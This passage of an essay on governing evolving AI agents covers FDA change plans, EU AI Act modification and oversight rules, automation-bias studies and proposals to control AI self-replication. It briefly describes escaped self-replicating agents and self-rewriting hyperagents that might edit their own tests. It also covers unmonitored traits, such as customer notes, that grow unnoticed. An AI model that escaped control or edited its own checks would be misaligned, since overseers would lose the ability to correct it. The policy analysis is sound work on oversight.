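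Weaknesses in the first approval also carry over to each update. The FDA doubted that the 300 patients were a good guide to current practice, and Imvaria then used the same patients to evaluate version 2. Both versions detected only 11.8% of patients whose lungs still worked well, although early diagnosis was one of the device's main attractions. Imvaria could update Fibresolve for years within its plan without improving this figure.

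### When a changed system becomes a new one in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone puts a high-risk AI system on the market. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

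Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out. The retailer's script would arguably fit that description, though the person who clicks "approve" on Fridays might make the case less clear.

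*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* says the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description has to be, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model. A vague description, such as "the agent will improve its replies", would cover nearly anything, while a precise one would cover only what the provider could predict. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises the problem of predicting changes for the plans that the EU is considering for medical devices. It adds that the cost of repeated assessments often leads makers to sell a model that never changes. Approval then has a large effect on which versions exist, because it stops the search for new ones.

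The definition in Article 3(23) also applies to one change at a time. If an agent's notes on people grow by about a word a week, probably no single week's change affects compliance, but a year's growth might. An authority could treat the whole year's growth as one change, but the definition does not specify which earlier version to compare with.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. It can therefore write the range of permitted changes, approve it and choose the versions within it. Authorities can check the documents later and the provider is liable for breaches, so the assessment is still a constraint, but it relies on the provider to notice what matters.

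The retailer's email agent would not count as high-risk, so none of this would apply to it. It would eventually apply if the firm used a similar agent to rank job applicants. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect days earlier, on 27 July. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026, gives both dates. At one generation a week, the agents would go through about 70 generations during the first delay.

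### Overseers who can stop the system

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

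These powers apply to a system that is already running. An overseer can reject a ranking of job applicants or stop the agent that produced it, but Article 14 gives her no say in which configuration replaces that agent. She might affect the choice indirectly if the firm counted her corrections against a variant. Her judgment would then become part of the proxy score, and how often she spots mistakes would matter a good deal.

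Experiments suggest that she would often miss one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants followed a discriminatory system's advice on hiring and lending as readily as a fair one's. People who decided without AI showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested a need for guidance on when to override the system.

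Awareness of the problem may not be enough either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), with 44 doctors in Pakistan who each had 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received advice from a language model that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for doctors whose advice didn't contain those errors. The trial was small, and it can't show how much worse the doctors would have done without the training.

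Overseers do help in some conditions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So an overseer is most useful on tasks she does better than the system, and a search that improves the system on a good score steadily reduces the number of those tasks.

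These experiments measured decisions about single cases, so they are weaker evidence about the stop button, which an overseer might use after a string of complaints or one obvious disaster. For Fibresolve, the FDA relied on the labelling to address the risk that doctors would depend too heavily on the result. The labelling warns them against basing decisions on it alone.

### Controlling reproduction itself

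Neither the FDA's plans nor the EU Act regulates copying itself. In the exchange over evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry proposed keeping AI reproduction under complete, centralised human control. Boudry, their critic, supports only a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. He distrusts the precautionary principle, which he blames for needless deaths from fossil fuels after countries turned against nuclear power. But he thinks self-replicating machinery is dangerous enough to justify a ban, because a virus can do great harm without wanting anything. He still expects milder outcomes than the worst forecasts, since parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. He would use domesticated AIs to hunt down any that escaped.

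The four rules would ask very different things of the retailer:

| Rule | What the retailer would have to do | Effect on the growing notes |
|---|---|---|
| FDA-style change plan | List what the script may change, set tests and limits, assess the risks, and seek approval for anything else | Stops the growth if a limit covers the notes |
| EU AI Act, if the agent ranked job applicants | Document planned changes, reassess after a substantial unplanned one, and let overseers override or stop the agent | Depends on whether anyone treats the growth as a change |
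| Complete, centralised control of reproduction | Put every act of copying under a central human authority | Depends on whether that authority looks at the notes |
| Ban on releasing self-replicating agents | Nothing new, since the script copies agents only inside the firm | None |

Boudry's ban is the easiest to obey and protects against agents that escape, as he intended. It does not address the retailer's problem, because the retailer's agents never copy themselves.

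The effect of the stricter proposal depends on what "centralised" means. If it means one person at the firm controls all copying, the head of customer service already does, and the notes still grow. If it means a public authority controls copying, the retailer would need permission for 52 winners a year, and an official with thousands of such requests would have even less time for each than she does. An authority could instead approve ranges of changes, which would make the proposal similar to the FDA's plans.

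A requirement for complete human control would also be hard to apply inside AI companies. Sumner arguably controlled the copying in the Bun rewrite because he had asked for the scripts that launched the copies of Claude, though Claude wrote many of those scripts. Requiring him to decide on every copy would have made the project impossible, but accepting his general instruction would have required very little of him.

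### What a range can cover

The FDA's method provides the best defence so far of the owner-selection view. Suppose the retailer's head of customer service decides in January that no agent may write notes more than 15 words longer than the current average of 60, and has the script discard any variant that exceeds this limit. Even if she doesn't look at another variant all year, the owner has still decided something about which lineages can persist. The limit also passes the removal test, because if someone who would sign any range had taken her place in January, the notes would have grown to 125 words by December.

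But she would probably not get 60-word notes. At the worked model's rate of growth, the notes would reach the 75-word limit after about 12 weeks and then stay near it. When more of a trait improves results slightly, a search tends to push that trait to the limit of the range. An owner should therefore set each limit at a level she would be content with permanently, not at the worst level she would tolerate for a week.

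A change plan can still miss traits that nobody thought to list. It requires new approval for anything outside the range, which is much safer than the retailer's default of letting through anything that nobody checks. But this only works if someone notices the change. If nobody had measured the notes, every winner would have appeared to be within the plan, and the firm could have truthfully certified that it had followed the plan all year.

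The impact assessment is the part of the plan most likely to prevent this, because it makes someone ask what else a modification could affect. A person who had to list the risks of letting agents change how much they store about customers might well have thought of privacy. But in the study that Eglovitch describes, makers reported this part least often, and 28% of the authorised plans did not report one. The study that the FDA demands after sale can also expose a problem that nobody listed, though only after the device has affected patients.

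How much a list can cover also depends on what the search can edit. The retailer's script changes prompts, access to records and memory settings, so the firm could easily list every kind of edit, even if it couldn't foresee every consequence. A list of permitted edits would be useless for hyperagents, which can rewrite any of their own code. Their owner would have to set limits on behaviour instead, with a separate test for each, and keep those tests where the agents couldn't edit them.
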